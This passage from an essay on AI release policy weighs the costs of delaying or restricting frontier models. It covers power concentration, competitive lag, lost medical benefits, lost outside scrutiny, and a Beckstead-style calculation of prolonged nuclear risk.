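A restriction that keeps a capability from criminals also means that fewer people and companies have it. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company with the best model can gain advantages that outlast its technical lead, such as lower costs from operating at scale and network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, a company with even a slightly better model may get most of the rewards. These predictions come from a conceptual model, which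 does not measure how strong the effects are among AI companies.

Political power could be harder to win back than market share. Cottier thought that if anyone misused AI to cause an existential catastrophe, it would most likely be a single large actor such as a government. He raised the possibility that such an actor might use AI to make its values permanent. Keeping a model from the public doesn't protect against that, and could give the actor more time without an equally powerful rival. Clymer and colleagues, who favour caution about the most dangerous systems, accept that wider spread can reduce the concentration of power, strengthen defences and share the benefits of AI.

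A delay is also less likely to concentrate power when rivals catch up quickly. If another developer publishes an equivalent after four months, the first company can't use its model to dominate anything for long. Someone who dismisses the long-run benefits of delay for this reason should also worry less about the risk of concentrated power. Both the benefits and the risk are larger when a restriction covers the whole field and lasts for years.

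People also lose benefits while they wait. If wider access to a model would have led researchers to a medicine six months sooner, and the medicine saves 10,000 lives a year, 5,000 people die because of the delay. (These numbers are invented too.) A century later, society has the medicine either way, but the delay's effect on the people who died is permanent. The loss is much smaller if the researchers can use a hosted version of the same model, and larger if a developer withholds the model from everyone.

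Scrutiny lost to a delay can't always be made up later. Outside researchers can study a model's faults once its developer releases the weights, but by then the developer may have trained successors with the same faults and sold them to millions of people. Delaying a release can also leave governments uninformed about a model while its developer uses it internally. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that the American and British AI institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track those used inside companies. They recommended that developers quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks in internal models, which would let a developer delay a release without hiding the danger.

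A developer that delays alone may fall behind its rivals. If the leader is three months ahead and stops training for four months, it ends up a month behind. If it delays only the public release and keeps training, it can keep its technical lead but may lose customers, and with them some of the money for its next model. The delay does lasting harm if a less careful company takes the lead and keeps it. But the lead has changed hands quickly enough that a single six-week delay, like Anthropic's in late 2026, probably wouldn't determine which company leads in the long run. A coordinated delay avoids much of this problem if all the strongest developers take part.

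Finally, a long slowdown could leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. Beckstead illustrates this with nuclear war. For the coming century, he puts the chance that major nuclear powers go to war at 1%, the chance that their war turns into a major nuclear one at 1%, and the chance that this wipes out humanity at 1%. If faster progress carried humanity through this dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, and the chance of war fell by 1% as a result, the risk of extinction would fall by

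$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-8}.$$

Beckstead estimates humanity's expected future at 10 billion years or more, so this tiny reduction would be worth 100 expected years of civilisation. By the same reasoning, slowing all progress by a year could lose 100 expected years. But Beckstead admits that somebody else could make a similar calculation with the opposite result, for example because faster progress also brings new weapons sooner. Delaying the public release of one hacking model by six months would hardly affect the risk of nuclear war. Slowing the whole frontier for several years might affect it, but nobody knows whether that would raise or lower the risk.
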